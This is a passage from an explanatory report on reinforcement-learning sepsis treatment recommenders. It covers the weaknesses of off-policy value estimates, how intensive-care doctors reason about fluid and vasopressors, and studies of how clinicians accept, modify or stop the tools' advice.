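The denominator of each fraction is also a weakness, because nobody knows the true probability that a doctor would choose a given dose. Developers estimate it with another model, which needs to be calibrated, meaning that when it gives a choice a probability of 30%, doctors make that choice about 30% of the time. *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) found that deep neural networks were badly calibrated on sepsis data, and that a simple method based on similar patients was better calibrated and gave better value estimates. Small errors multiply across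 windows, so if doctors choose a treatment 50% of the time and the model estimates 40%, the weight of a patient who got that treatment in 14 windows is 23 times too large.

Other methods avoid weights by predicting outcomes. The simplest uses the program's own estimates of how well its choices will work. It is also the least reliable, because training favors choices that the program overrates. Fitted Q-evaluation, which Frost and colleagues used in their diabetes simulation, uses a separate model instead. In the stroke study, the program's own estimates were 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q-evaluation. Even the separate model has little data on treatments that doctors rarely gave, and in the diabetes simulation its estimates were far too high on windowed data.

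A doubly robust estimator combines a model with weights. Yu and Huang (2023) give the form for a single decision:

V = V̂(s) + [π(s,a) / μ(s,a)] × (r − R̂(s,a))

The model first predicts the value of the tool's policy for the patient, V̂(s). The estimator then corrects that prediction using the difference between the actual reward r and the reward R̂(s,a) that the model predicted for the treatment given. Suppose the model predicts 50 for the tool's treatment and doctors choose that treatment half the time, which gives the correction a weight of 2. A patient who received a different treatment counts as 50. A patient who received the tool's treatment counts as 50 + 2 × (100 − 50) = 150 if they survived and 50 + 2 × (−100 − 50) = −250 if they died. Over many patients, the average is right if either the model or the weights are right. If both are wrong, the estimate may be wrong too.

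In the 2018 tests, a model-based estimate put the trained policy's value at about 70. With the discount that Gottesman and colleagues used, a policy that saved everyone would be worth only about 50 unless it also made stays much shorter. A weighted doubly robust estimator gave more believable values and rated the trained policy above the doctors' treatment. A weighted estimator that didn't use the model showed no such advantage, so the apparent gain may have come from the model overestimating the policy's value.

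Confidence bounds are the last common defence. Developers usually compute them by bootstrapping, which means redrawing the test patients at random many times, with repeats, and recalculating the score each time. The AI Clinician's developers picked the model with the highest lower bound, a sensible guard against choosing a policy that was only lucky. With the five invented patients, however, every redraw that includes A or B gives a score of exactly 100, and the 8% that include neither give no score. The 95% interval therefore runs from 100 to 100, even though the effective sample size is only 1.8 patients.

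Dutta, Liu and Tang, in *Clarifying Uncertainty Quantification in Off-Policy Evaluation*, nevertheless argue for intervals over effective sample size as the common measure of uncertainty. Effective sample size comes from importance sampling and doesn't describe the error of other methods, such as fitted Q-evaluation. Even within importance sampling, the same weights can produce a more or less certain estimate, depending on how much the rewards vary. They also propose testing in simulation whether the intervals contain the true value as often as they should, which is the right test and one the invented example would fail. A hospital reading a single study would be sensible to ask for both the interval and the effective sample size, and to distrust a narrow interval that comes with a tiny effective sample size.

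None of these repairs corrects for hidden confounding. According to *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023), doctors in the MIMIC-III sepsis data probably acted on information missing from the database. If so, the weights and the outcome models are both wrong.

### Two estimators on the same 500 patients

In a November 2026 study, *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues applied several of these checks at once. They trained a language model to propose the treatments that doctors would choose. A separate value model then picks the best of eight proposals. They scored the system and several alternatives on 500 MIMIC-III patients, of whom 15.2% died. A patient's total reward can range from −1 to +1.

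| Policy | Doubly robust estimate (95% interval) | Fitted Q-evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors, as modelled from the records | 0.667 (0.644 to 0.691) | 0.567 |
| Random treatment | −1.498 (−1.996 to 0.838) | 0.395 |
| Deep model in the style of the AI Clinician | −0.517 (−0.695 to 1.105) | 0.646 |
| Language model imitating doctors | −0.108 (−0.367 to 1.411) | 0.583 |
| Best of eight proposals | 1.022 (0.821 to 1.195) | 0.678 |
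| Best of eight, avoiding uncertain proposals | 0.881 (0.762 to 0.968) | 0.685 |

Two of the doubly robust estimates are impossible. The estimate for random treatment is below the minimum, and the one for the first best-of-eight version is above the maximum. For the deep model, one method gives a value far below the doctors' and the other gives a value above it. The imitating model, which should behave much like the doctors, gets a negative score from one method and about the same score as the doctors from the other.

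Pei and colleagues base their claim on the last row, where the system scores higher than the doctors by both methods. Its doubly robust advantage is 0.214 (95% interval 0.091 to 0.300). They argue that the two methods fail in different ways, so agreement between them is stronger evidence than either result alone. This is fair, but the methods are not independent, because both use the same fitted models. The methods also agree only on the direction of the benefit. By the rough conversion from value to mortality used earlier for the AI Clinician, an estimate of 0.881 corresponds to about 2% of patients dying and an estimate of 0.685 to about 13%.

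The doctors' row provides another check because their true result is known. With 15.2% mortality and about ten windows per patient, the doctors' value should be near 0.64, but fitted Q-evaluation gives 0.567. That error of about 0.07 is more than half of the 0.118 gain the method estimates for the new system.

Pei and colleagues report several signs that their estimates may be unreliable. The effective sample size was low for every policy that departed from the modelled doctors, even the one that imitated them. The cap altered nearly half of the ratios for the best-of-eight system, and 91.8% when the value model could choose freely among all 25 treatments, for which fitted Q-evaluation gave a similar score. The intervals treat the trained models as fixed, so they leave out how much the result would change on retraining. In 571 patients from a Beijing hospital, the estimated gain over doctors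 was 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172. Pei and colleagues had by then constrained every policy so that its choices overlapped with the doctors', and random treatment scored 0.330, the same as the doctors.

Other recent work has the same difficulty. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Management* (Purwanti, Hasya Puspa Kasih and Chandra Satria Arisgraha, 2026) reports that its model beat the doctors under three estimators.

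| Estimator | Doctors | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted importance sampling | 8.60 | 9.18 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 17.76 | 18.42 |
| Weighted doubly robust | 17.50 | 17.80 |

The three gains are between 0.3 and 0.7, while the estimates of the value of the doctors' own decisions differ by about 9. Until someone explains that difference, the gains are weak support. Chun (2026), in a thesis at the University of California, Los Angeles, compared three ways of learning from doctors' decisions and found that the estimates varied widely and their confidence intervals overlapped.

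### Choosing the winner after the fact

A developer who tries many policies and reports the best one will tend to pick one that scored well partly by luck. The choice of reward adds more luck, since the reward both trains the policy and scores it. In *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, Yu and Huang trained policies on 14,012 MIMIC-III patients with seven different rewards. Estimated mortality ranged from 11.3% to 17.2%, compared with 14.5% for the doctors. Four of the seven policies had lower estimated mortality, one had the same and two had higher. Reporting only the best result would have made the paper look much stronger, but Yu and Huang published all seven, so a reader can see that the large reduction depends on the reward.

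Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, trained 69,120 models to choose ventilator settings for patients with covid-19, using data from 1,118 admissions, and found 17,182 policies that scored well. They then scored these policies again with a different balance between short-term goals, such as oxygen levels, and final outcomes, such as survival. This time, 44% did poorly. Passing this test doesn't prove that a policy helps patients, but the test is an easy way to discard policies whose scores depend on one arbitrary choice of balance.

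Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, ran more than 17,000 evaluations on sepsis data and found that results changed considerably with the estimator and the reward. In some set-ups, random treatment scored better than the trained programs. They criticised earlier studies for leaving out such simple comparisons, which would have taken little effort and exposed the problem.

A statistically significant gain can also be misleading. In the stroke study, the program's gain over doctors was 0.0069 (p = 0.048) under the standard reward, and 0.0101 (p = 0.0002) after the researcher added a penalty for early worsening. When the researcher adjusted the reward for how sick patients were on arrival, the gain fell to 0.0025 (p = 0.29). The study ends with a six-step checklist that starts by requiring fitted Q-evaluation. It also requires checks on whether the data cover the recommended treatments,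 on confounding, on a method from outside reinforcement learning, and on whether results hold across subgroups. The AI Clinician paper doesn't report fitted Q-evaluation, though it came out before the 2019 guidelines.

### What a credible report must show

A hospital can ask a developer for the following, most of which needs no new data:

- The doctors' actual mortality, next to the figure each estimator gives for the doctors' policy. If a method misses the known result by three points, it can't support a claimed gain of three points.
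- The effective sample size for the final policy, the number of deaths among the patients who carry the weight, and how long they stayed compared with everyone else.
- The share of the total weight that falls on the few heaviest patients, and the share of ratios that the developer capped.
- Proof that the model of doctors' choices is calibrated, especially for the sickest patients.
- Scores from the same estimators for random treatment, for no treatment and for the doctors' most common choice. If a policy that would kill patients scores well, the score for the tool means nothing.
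- Results from at least two estimators that fail in different ways, converted into expected mortality.
- A statement of which policy the developer scored. It should be the one that doctors will see on the screen.
- The number of models, random seeds and rewards the developer tried, and confirmation that the test patients played no part in choosing among them.
- The size of the gain under a different reward, and after adjustment for how sick patients were at the start.
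- Intervals that include the variation from retraining the models as well as from redrawing the patients.

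## Comparing the recommendations with how intensive-care doctors decide

A recommender could meet every demand on that list and still go unused, because doctors already have their own way of choosing treatment. A fixed dose every four hours doesn't fit well with how they decide, and for vasopressors this mismatch can be dangerous.

### How experts reach a decision

In the 1970s, Arthur Elstein and two colleagues proposed that doctors form a few hypotheses early on, then look for findings that would confirm or reject them. According to *Clinical Reasoning, Pathophysiology, and Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care* (Réa-Neto and Vieira, 2026), later research added that experienced doctors also use "illness scripts", mental pictures of a disease that link who gets it, how it works, what it looks like and how it usually develops. They recognise a script quickly and turn to slower analysis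 when something doesn't fit. In a related theory, the recognition-primed decision model, experts recognise the situation, think of a plan that usually works, and look for another only if they see a problem with it.

Suppose a man with pneumonia is flushed and warm, with a mean blood pressure of 54 mmHg. His doctor recognises that infection has widened his blood vessels and considers norepinephrine. His swollen legs don't fit this explanation, so she checks his heart with ultrasound before deciding whether to give fluid. If his pressure hasn't risen an hour after the drug starts, she reconsiders the diagnosis.

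Doctors also have to act before they are sure. In Pauker and Kassirer's threshold model, if a treatment brings a gain B to patients who need it and a harm H to those who don't, it is worth giving when the probability of need is above H / (B + H). Suppose fluid does three units of good to a patient whose heart responds to it and one unit of harm to a patient whose heart doesn't. The threshold is then 1/4. *Exploring the Integration of AI in Sepsis Management* (Micocci, Kettley-Linsell and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that about half of fluid treatments fail to raise the heart's output. The probability of benefit is therefore about 1/2, so on these figures the doctor should give fluid.

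A doctor can do better by giving a little fluid and watching the response than by giving a full litre at once. Suppose a litre benefits half of patients by 3 units and harms the other half by 1 unit. Giving everyone a litre then has an average benefit of 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 unit. If she gives 250 mL first and the rest only to patients who respond, the others suffer perhaps a quarter of the harm. Even if the delay reduces the responders' benefit by 0.2 units, the average is 0.5 × 2.8 − 0.5 × 0.25 ≈ 1.28 units. In an April 2026 study by Sivaraman and colleagues, one doctor said that "response to treatment is diagnostic information".

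That study began with two researchers joining six intensive-care teams on morning rounds in four hospitals. Each team had 4 to 10 people, usually including senior and junior doctors, a pharmacist and nurses, and reviewed 5 to 10 patients in about two hours. Nurses and trainees reported on each patient and proposed a plan, which the group discussed and a senior clinician approved. Between rounds, nurses often adjust the vasopressor within limits that a doctor has set.

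The interview study *Understanding the processes involved in sepsis recognition across clinical contexts* identified four ways clinicians recognise sepsis, one of which was following a protocol. Many participants used more than one, and those with more years of practice did not use more complex methods. So a tool can't simply follow the steps of a standard expert.

### What a dose every four hours leaves out

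The AI Clinician is the clearest example of the contrast, because it recommends a dose from the patient's current state alone.

| | Intensive-care team | AI Clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | An explanation of why this patient is unwell | The recorded state that the patient's readings match best |
| Evidence | Readings, physical examination, ultrasound, the patient's appearance | Readings in the record |
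| History | How the patient responded to earlier treatment | Only what the current readings capture |
| Form of the plan | Often conditional: give fluid, add a vasopressor if the pressure stays low | One fluid level and one vasopressor level |
| Next review | Minutes to hours, depending on risk | Four hours |
| Purpose of a dose | To treat, and sometimes to learn | To raise the estimated chance of survival |

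A program trained with reinforcement learning plans over a sequence of decisions, so it could in principle learn to give a small test dose and act on the result. To do that, it needs data on how the patient responded. A blood pressure of 62 is encouraging if it has risen from 50 and worrying if it has fallen from 75, but the program may assign both patients to the same state.

Staff also choose doses to reach a target, and a recommended dose doesn't come with one. Micocci and colleagues showed doctors and nurses at three London hospitals the record of a 45-year-old woman with a SOFA score of 15. Seven hours into her treatment, her mean arterial pressure was 99 mmHg, far above the usual target of 65. The AI Clinician recommended about a third of the vasopressor dose she was receiving (0.07 against 0.20) and nearly twice the fluid. A senior nurse could not understand why the patient should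 have any vasopressor once she had passed the target. A junior nurse objected to the extra fluid because the patient was passing little urine and might be overloaded. Both were willing to follow parts of the advice. The study had fewer than ten participants and used one patient's record, so it gives examples of objections but can't show how common they are.

Newer designs remove some of these differences. The recommender in the October 2026 paper by Sivaraman and colleagues takes earlier treatments as an input and chooses among broad plans instead of exact doses. Its plans still don't include steps that depend on how the patient responds. For their experiment with 228 physicians, the researchers had to add two to four conditional options for each patient, such as a small amount of fluid followed by a vasopressor if the fluid failed.

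### Sudden changes in vasopressor dose

A program without memory can treat a patient who is stable because of a drug the same way as one who is stable without it. Suppose two patients have the same readings, including a mean pressure of 66. One has been on norepinephrine at 0.5 μg/kg/min for a day, and the other has never had it. If the program's inputs leave out the current dose, it recommends the same dose for both. Following a recommendation of 0.1 would start one patient on a drug they don't need and cut the other's dose by four-fifths in one step.

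Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020) explain in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* why sudden dose changes matter more for vasopressors than for fluid. Fluid takes hours to leave the circulation, but the body clears half of a dose of norepinephrine within seconds or minutes. A sudden cut can therefore make blood pressure collapse, and a sudden increase can drive it too high or disturb the heart's rhythm. For this reason, doctors usually raise and lower vasopressors gradually.

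To see whether a trained program would do the same, Jia and colleagues rebuilt an earlier deep model by Raghu, Komorowski and others and ran it on the records of 2,160 patients. It chose among five vasopressor levels, with typical doses of 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786 μg/kg/min. They counted the patients for whom the dose went from nothing to the top level, or back, in a single step. Then they trained a modified version. It received the change from the previous dose as an extra input, and during training it paid a penalty proportional to

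max(|change in dose| − 0.75, 0)

| | Doctors | Original model | Modified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a jump between no drug and the top level | 57 (2.6%) | 756 (35%) | 170 (7.9%) |
| Share of time on a vasopressor | 15% | 38% | 24% |
| Estimated value | 7.16 | 10.9 | 8.07 |

The modification removed more than three-quarters of the jumps, but the program still made them three times as often as doctors did. The penalty also doesn't apply to a jump from the lowest dose to the highest, because that change is 0.786 − 0.04 = 0.746, just under the limit.

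About three-quarters of the model's estimated advantage over doctors disappeared when the jumps were removed. That advantage may never have been real, because the estimate came from a fitted model of how patients respond, and the doctors' records contained very few such jumps. If it was real, avoiding the jumps would mean that fewer patients survive.

More than one algorithm recommends sudden changes in vasopressor dose. Fang, Liu and Gong (2024), in *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*, tested a model that outputs an exact dose instead of a dose level. Its recommended vasopressor dose changed by more than 0.75 μg/kg/min between two time points in 21% of cases, compared with 2.45% for doctors. They also found that doctors gave different doses to patients in the same recorded state because the doctors took each patient's history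 into account. Choudhary and colleagues, who built the public test bed from the AI Clinician's patient model, warn that the best policies in it may contain many sudden vasopressor changes for the same reason.

A simple cap on the dose would prevent the worst recommendations, but Fang and colleagues object that patients tolerate different doses. They instead use a transformer that processes the patient's whole course of treatment and learns from doctors' records which sequences to avoid. In their tests, it reduced the rate of these excessive doses and sudden changes to zero.

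Both teams used the records of patients who were receiving other treatment to count changes in a model's recommendations. Patients treated as the model recommended would have had different readings, so the true number of large changes could be higher or lower. A large change can be right, for example when a patient's blood pressure collapses, but a rate 8 to 13 times the doctors' is hard to explain by emergencies that the doctors missed.

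### Twenty-four clinicians and the AI Clinician

In a 2023 study, Sivaraman and colleagues watched 24 clinicians use the AI Clinician. All of them treated sepsis in intensive care at one large academic hospital system in the eastern United States. Fifteen were senior doctors, three were fellows (qualified doctors in specialist training), and six were advanced practice providers, who are not doctors but make treatment decisions. In a video call lasting 20 to 50 minutes, each clinician thought aloud while deciding how to treat four real patients from MIMIC-IV.

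The researchers selected moments when the tool's advice differed from what most doctors had done for similar patients. For both fluid and vasopressor, participants chose to start or increase it, reduce or stop it, or leave it unchanged. They saw no advice for the first patient and a plain-text recommendation for the second. For the third, they saw a chart of the five readings that most influenced which state the patient was placed in. For the fourth, they saw five treatments ranked by estimated value and how often doctors had chosen each.

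Sivaraman and colleagues had expected people to accept or reject the advice. Half of them did neither.

| Behaviour | Clinicians | Decisions made with the tool | Decisions it did not influence | Decisions that took all its advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore: kept to their own assessment | 7 | 21 | 21 | 0 |
| Negotiate: took some parts and changed others | 12 | 36 | 18 | 6 |
| Consider: followed it fully or not at all | 3 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
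| Rely: accepted at least part every time | 2 | 6 | 0 | 3 |

The tool had no influence on 45 of the 72 decisions, and participants followed its advice completely in 12. Participants who negotiated sometimes gave the recommended fluid but not the vasopressor, changed the amount, or postponed one treatment to see whether the other worked. They were more willing to compromise when the patient seemed stable. They also rated the tool more useful than the other participants did (4.6 against 2.8 on a seven-point scale). Seniority didn't predict how participants responded to the tool, and both who relied on it were senior doctors.

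Explanations improved participants' opinions of the advice but did not make them follow it more often. Compared with plain text, the chart of readings raised the tool's rated usefulness by 0.83 points and its reported effect on confidence by 1.08 points. Participants fully agreed with the tool about 42% of the time, however the researchers presented the advice. Without any advice, they made the same choice 33% of the time, a difference of about two of the 24 decisions in each condition. The explanations also made cases feel harder. One doctor had assumed that the advice depended on the pressure in the large veins, found that the chart listed a kidney test instead, and spent effort working out why.

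The study's design limits what these figures can show. Every participant saw the four displays in the same order, so ratings may have risen partly because participants got used to the tool. The researchers also chose cases likely to produce disagreement, so low agreement is to be expected.

The team behind Sepsis Watch, the alert system in which a nurse reviews the output and phones the doctor, had already focused on checking the model at their own hospital, involving front-line staff, and leaving the decision to the doctor, rather than on explaining the model. In *The Human Body is a Black Box*, Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2020) point out that doctors rely on laboratory tests without knowing exactly how they work, because regulators make sure that the tests are reliable. A recommender's developers could also involve staff and leave the decision to doctors, but a recommended dose is much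 harder to check than an alert.

### What the clinicians disputed

Many of the participants' objections in 2023 concerned how the tool represents the problem, so a better explanation would not have answered them.

Eleven of the 24 participants wanted more bedside information before deciding. They would have raised the patient's legs to see whether the returning blood improved the heart's output, or looked at the heart with ultrasound. Some trusted these tests more than anything in the tool's data. They couldn't do the tests in the study, which may have made them more willing to listen to the tool's advice than they would be on a ward.

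The doctors found the doses strange. The tool's middle fluid level was 75 mL over four hours, which one doctor compared to "sprinkling water on her". Most of the levels are tiny because patients in the records received little fluid in most four-hour windows. Four hours seemed a reasonable interval for stable patients but too long to commit to a risky treatment. A doctor who gives fluid to a borderline patient wants to check on them again in an hour or two.

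Eight participants expected the tool to follow the guidelines, which put fluid before vasopressors, and lost confidence when it did not. Five, especially the more experienced, judged it against their own practice. They thought it reflected the decisions of less skilled clinicians, which made its advice easy to dismiss. Two thought it sometimes recommended too much fluid, a tendency they also saw in many other clinicians.

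Doctors did not always object to an exact dose. One senior doctor who already agreed with the general plan was glad to let the tool set the amount of fluid because it meant one less decision to make. The doctor chose the treatment and left the detail to the tool, which is nearly the reverse of how developers describe the benefit.

### Eight kinds of information instead of one answer

For the study published in April 2026, Sivaraman and colleagues dropped the assumption that a tool must recommend something. They broke its output into eight kinds of information, which they call reasoning cues:

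- readings that the patient shares with similar past patients
- readings that are unusual among them
- the risk of a bad outcome
- whether that risk differs between treatment plans
- how often doctors chose a given plan
- whether most doctors agreed on one plan
- the mere mention of a plan
- a recommended plan

All eight came from the 100 past patients most like the current one. The researchers combined them into seven displays and tested the displays on 25 fellows. Each fellow talked through four complicated cases, three with a display and one without.

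One case was a man in his 70s, 52 hours into his stay, who was on several vasopressors and needed more and more oxygen, possibly because of excess fluid. Every display for him mentioned diuretics in some way. Of the 19 fellows who saw a display, 12 considered giving a diuretic, and nine of those did. Of the six who saw no display, one considered it. If the displays had made no difference, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur by chance about one time in 16, so the evidence that they influenced the fellows is suggestive but not strong. It doesn't show that the displays improved decisions, because the man's actual doctors gave no diuretic at that point and no one knows which choice was better.

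In another case, a cue had an effect its designers didn't plan. The display flagged a woman's history of heart-valve disease as unusual. Such a history is normally a reason not to give more fluid. Four of the five fellows who saw the display looked for other signs of heart trouble, decided that the old problem had resolved, and concluded that she could take more fluid. None of the six who didn't see the display gave her more than a litre, though her real doctors had.

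In four instances, a fellow dropped a plan after learning that few doctors had chosen it. When a display showed no difference in risk between plans, some fellows were reassured that either would do and followed their usual practice. Direct recommendations mainly confirmed what fellows already thought. All six fellows who saw the advice to wean the man off his second vasopressor accepted it, but most of the fellows who didn't see it had the same idea.

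Sivaraman and colleagues concluded from these sessions and the interviews with the teams that a cue must meet three conditions to be useful. One is that it concerns a decision that is really open. Clinicians start antibiotics and early fluid more or less by protocol and saw no role for software there. They differ widely on how much fluid to give later and on when to withdraw treatments as a patient recovers. Doctors usually withdraw treatments one at a time, but one fellow said the survival estimates helped with the bolder step of giving a diuretic to a patient still on vasopressors.

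A cue also has to fit what the doctor is trying to work out at that moment. Fellows wanted to form their own impression first, and to hear about unusual readings when a patient wasn't improving. Some thought the display should show the risk of death, while others were thinking about how to get the patient off vasopressors. They disliked options that no reasonable doctor would choose, and were just as frustrated when the display had too little data on the option they favoured.

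Finally, the information has to add to what doctors already know. In routine cases, doctors wanted only confirmation that they were following the guidelines, but in unusual cases they wanted what one called "true data", meaning plain figures on what happened to similar patients. They doubted that the system could account for complications such as liver failure, which changes how doctors treat low blood pressure.

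A single recommended dose can meet the first condition, since the amount of fluid is one of the open decisions. It does poorly on the other two because it is given as a finished answer whatever the doctor is working on, and it does not show the figures behind it. The evidence for the conditions is limited, however. Each display had only five or six decisions in each case, the fellows were early in their careers, and the study did not measure whether anyone made better decisions.

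### Whether a tool should agree with doctors

Most recommenders are meant to improve on doctors' decisions, and a tool that copied a doctor couldn't do that. It might still save work. One senior doctor in the 2023 study asked for a program that matched his own decisions 95% of the time, so that "you don't have to wake up". Such a tool might also bring a specialist's habits to a hospital that has no specialist.

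Advice helps a patient only when it differs from what the doctor would have done and the doctor follows it. If a tool's advice differs from the doctor's plan in 40% of decisions and doctors switch in a fifth of those, the tool can help in at most 8% of decisions. A first-year doctor in London told Micocci and colleagues that on a night shift they would rather ask a colleague, and would follow the AI Clinician only if it made sense and agreed with their own plan. The tool would never change a treatment if doctors used it this way.

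It's also unclear whom the tool should agree with. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a simulation study, doctors with the same information prescribed widely different doses. In the experiment with 228 physicians, only 47.1% of unaided participants' choices were ones that an expert panel rated best. The doctors who treated one of the four patients from 2023 had increased the vasopressor and left the fluid alone, while most senior doctors who saw her record without advice did the opposite. The AI Clinician's advice matched the senior doctors' choice, so a developer scoring it against the record would have counted it as an error.

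Some of the treatment decisions recorded in MIMIC-III look hazardous. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022), by a team that included Komorowski, defined four kinds that most doctors would call dangerous and counted them. When mean blood pressure was below 55 mmHg, doctors gave no vasopressor and little or no fluid 53.7% of the time. They gave the maximum dose of fluid in 37.4% of cases where patients had normal blood pressure, high pressure in the large veins and more than 10 litres of fluid already accumulated. The AI Clinician recommended fewer hazardous decisions in three of the four situations, with no significant difference in the fourth. In total, doctors made 21,489 hazardous decisions and the AI Clinician recommended 20,079, or 18,929 after the team retrained it with a penalty for such choices.

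The reduction is modest, and some of the doctors' choices may have been sound. The patients whose low blood pressure went untreated were less ill than the others, so doctors may have tolerated it on purpose. A patient with a brain injury may need high blood pressure. Avoiding four obvious mistakes is also weak evidence that the tool's unusual advice in other situations is sound. Even so, a program that perfectly copied the decisions in these records would copy any real mistakes among them.

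Expert reasoning has its own typical failures. Réa-Neto and Vieira describe doctors who settle on a diagnosis too early or give too much weight to the first thing they learned. A doctor may blame a patient's low blood pressure on widened blood vessels and keep raising the norepinephrine, when the cause is a failing heart or fluid pressing on it. A second opinion would be valuable here because it disagrees, but a flag on an unusual reading might show the doctor what he or she had overlooked, which a different recommended dose wouldn't.

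Agreement with doctors is still useful as a safety check. When a program recommends going from no vasopressor to the highest dose, which doctors almost never do, the program is probably wrong, because the harm from sudden changes is well understood. But trials comparing more fluid with an earlier vasopressor have found no difference in average mortality, so a disagreement between the program and the doctor over that choice is not evidence against either of them.

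Developers need evidence about outcomes to settle such cases, and several of the clinicians in 2023 said they would trust the tool after a randomised trial or a study in a leading journal. Sivaraman and colleagues point out that this is circular, because a trial can't show much unless doctors follow the advice, which they won't do until a trial supports it. They suggest that developers and specialists pick out particular recommendations for particular kinds of patient, test each one separately, and introduce them in stages. Doctors would then have a short list of tested claims to judge instead of a general-purpose tool, but the tool would lose much of the tailoring to individual patients that was the reason for building it.

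## Testing doctors' decisions with the advice in front of them

A recommended dose does nothing for a patient until a doctor acts on it. Doctors may follow the advice, change it, postpone it or ignore it, so patients receive the result of what Zhao calls a joint policy, made by the doctor and the tool together. Suppose the tool recommends treatment *r* in state *s* with probability π(s,r), and a doctor who has seen that recommendation gives treatment *a* with probability h(s,r,a). The joint policy is then

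π_joint(s,a) = Σᵣ π(s,r) h(s,r,a)

Off-policy evaluation of the tool ignores the doctor's decision, because it assumes that the doctor always gives the recommended treatment.

The doctor's part in a decision can matter more than the tool's. In an invented set of 100 decisions, a doctor without the tool gets 50 right and the tool gets 60 right. In 30 of them only the tool is right, and in 20 only the doctor is.

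| How the doctor uses the advice | Right decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | 50 |
| Always follows it | 60 |
| Accepts a fifth of it, good or bad | 50 + 6 − 4 = 52 |
| Accepts half of the good advice and a tenth of the bad | 50 + 15 − 2 = 63 |

Researchers call accepting bad advice over-reliance and rejecting good advice under-reliance. Doctors who accept advice haphazardly gain almost nothing from a tool that makes better decisions than they do, but doctors who can tell good advice from bad can outperform the tool.

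### How far advice moves a prescription

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive-care doctors to set fluid and vasopressor doses for the next hour. Each doctor set doses on a computer for 16 patients from the Boston records, the first four for practice. The doctors saw only the data for some patients. For others they also saw a chart of the doses other doctors had given to patients in the same state, the AI Clinician's doses, or the AI Clinician's doses with an explanation. The researchers measured how far these doses differed, in either direction, from those set by doctors who saw only the data.

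| Information added | Change in fluid (mL/h) | Change in vasopressor (μg/kg/min) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 (p = 0.872) | 0.04 (p = 0.201) |
| AI Clinician's doses | 90 (p = 0.002) | 0.05 (p = 0.010) |
| AI Clinician's doses with an explanation | 85 (p = 0.007) | 0.05 (p = 0.002) |

Seeing the AI Clinician's advice changed what doctors prescribed, but adding an explanation had no further effect on their prescriptions. The explanation listed the five readings closest to the average for the patient's state. This showed why the program had put the patient in that state, but not why patients in that state should get the recommended dose. Several participants thought the listed readings made no physiological sense.

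Doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were had no relation to how closely they followed the explained advice. Similarly, in the think-aloud study from the same year, explanations raised the tool's ratings but did not increase agreement with it. Doctors' approval of the explanations is therefore weak evidence that the explanations influence their decisions.

Doctors' doses became more alike when the recommended dose was lower than they usually chose, and more varied when it was higher. Neither doctors' attitudes to AI nor their years of experience predicted how closely they followed the advice.

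The experiment measured how much the advice changed doctors' decisions, but not whether those changes would help patients. Nobody knows the right dose for these patients, so an extra 90 mL an hour could be an improvement or a sign that doctors relied too much on the advice.

### Whether doctors stop dangerous advice

Testing doctors with plainly wrong advice avoids this difficulty. For *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), Festor, Nagendran and colleagues put 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor reviewed six patients, chose doses, saw the tool's recommendation and could then change the doses. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves. Four were safe and two involved extreme doses, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a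 patient with infected, leaking heart valves and raised blood pressure. At the end, each doctor said whether they would stop a machine that was about to give the recommended dose automatically.

Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. They either stopped or sought a senior or second opinion on 92% of the unsafe ones, which left about six of 76 unchallenged. Doctors with less than five years' experience in intensive care asked for another opinion more often than senior doctors did (70% against 28%), but there may be nobody to ask on a night shift.

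Unsafe advice still affected prescriptions, since a doctor can reject a dangerous dose and still move towards it. The average vasopressor dose moved by 0.08 μg/kg/min after an unsafe recommendation and by 0.01 after a safe one. The difference is partly because the unsafe doses were further from what doctors had planned. As a share of the gap between the doctor's first dose and the recommended one, the change did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice.

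Colleagues can also persuade doctors to accept an unsafe dose. In one unsafe case per doctor, the nurse made three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, switched from stopping the dose to accepting it.

Explanations again seemed to do little. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, analysed where 19 of these doctors looked. Their eyes rested on the tool's screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all the extra looks were at the recommended dose. Each explanation drew 94 looks in unsafe cases and 75 in safe ones, but the sample was too small to tell whether that difference was real. The doctors also did not look back at the chart or monitor more often after unsafe advice, as they might have if they were trying to work out what was wrong with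 it.

These results are encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. The unsafe doses were extreme, a third of all recommendations were unsafe, the doctors were under no time pressure, and the researchers had told them that nobody had yet tested the tool prospectively. The errors of real recommenders can be harder to spot. For the woman recovering from bypass surgery, the AI Clinician recommended a vasopressor dose of 0.13 μg/kg/min, which would have looked ordinary in another patient.

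### Scoring a decision when nobody knows the right answer

In most decisions about sepsis treatment, several treatments are reasonable. Scoring doctors on whether they match the treatment the patient actually received would penalise them for choosing a better one. Researchers can instead ask experts to rate the possible treatments beforehand and count how often doctors choose a highly rated one. In a 2021 study of antidepressants, *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, five specialists in psychiatric drugs determined which recommendations were correct.

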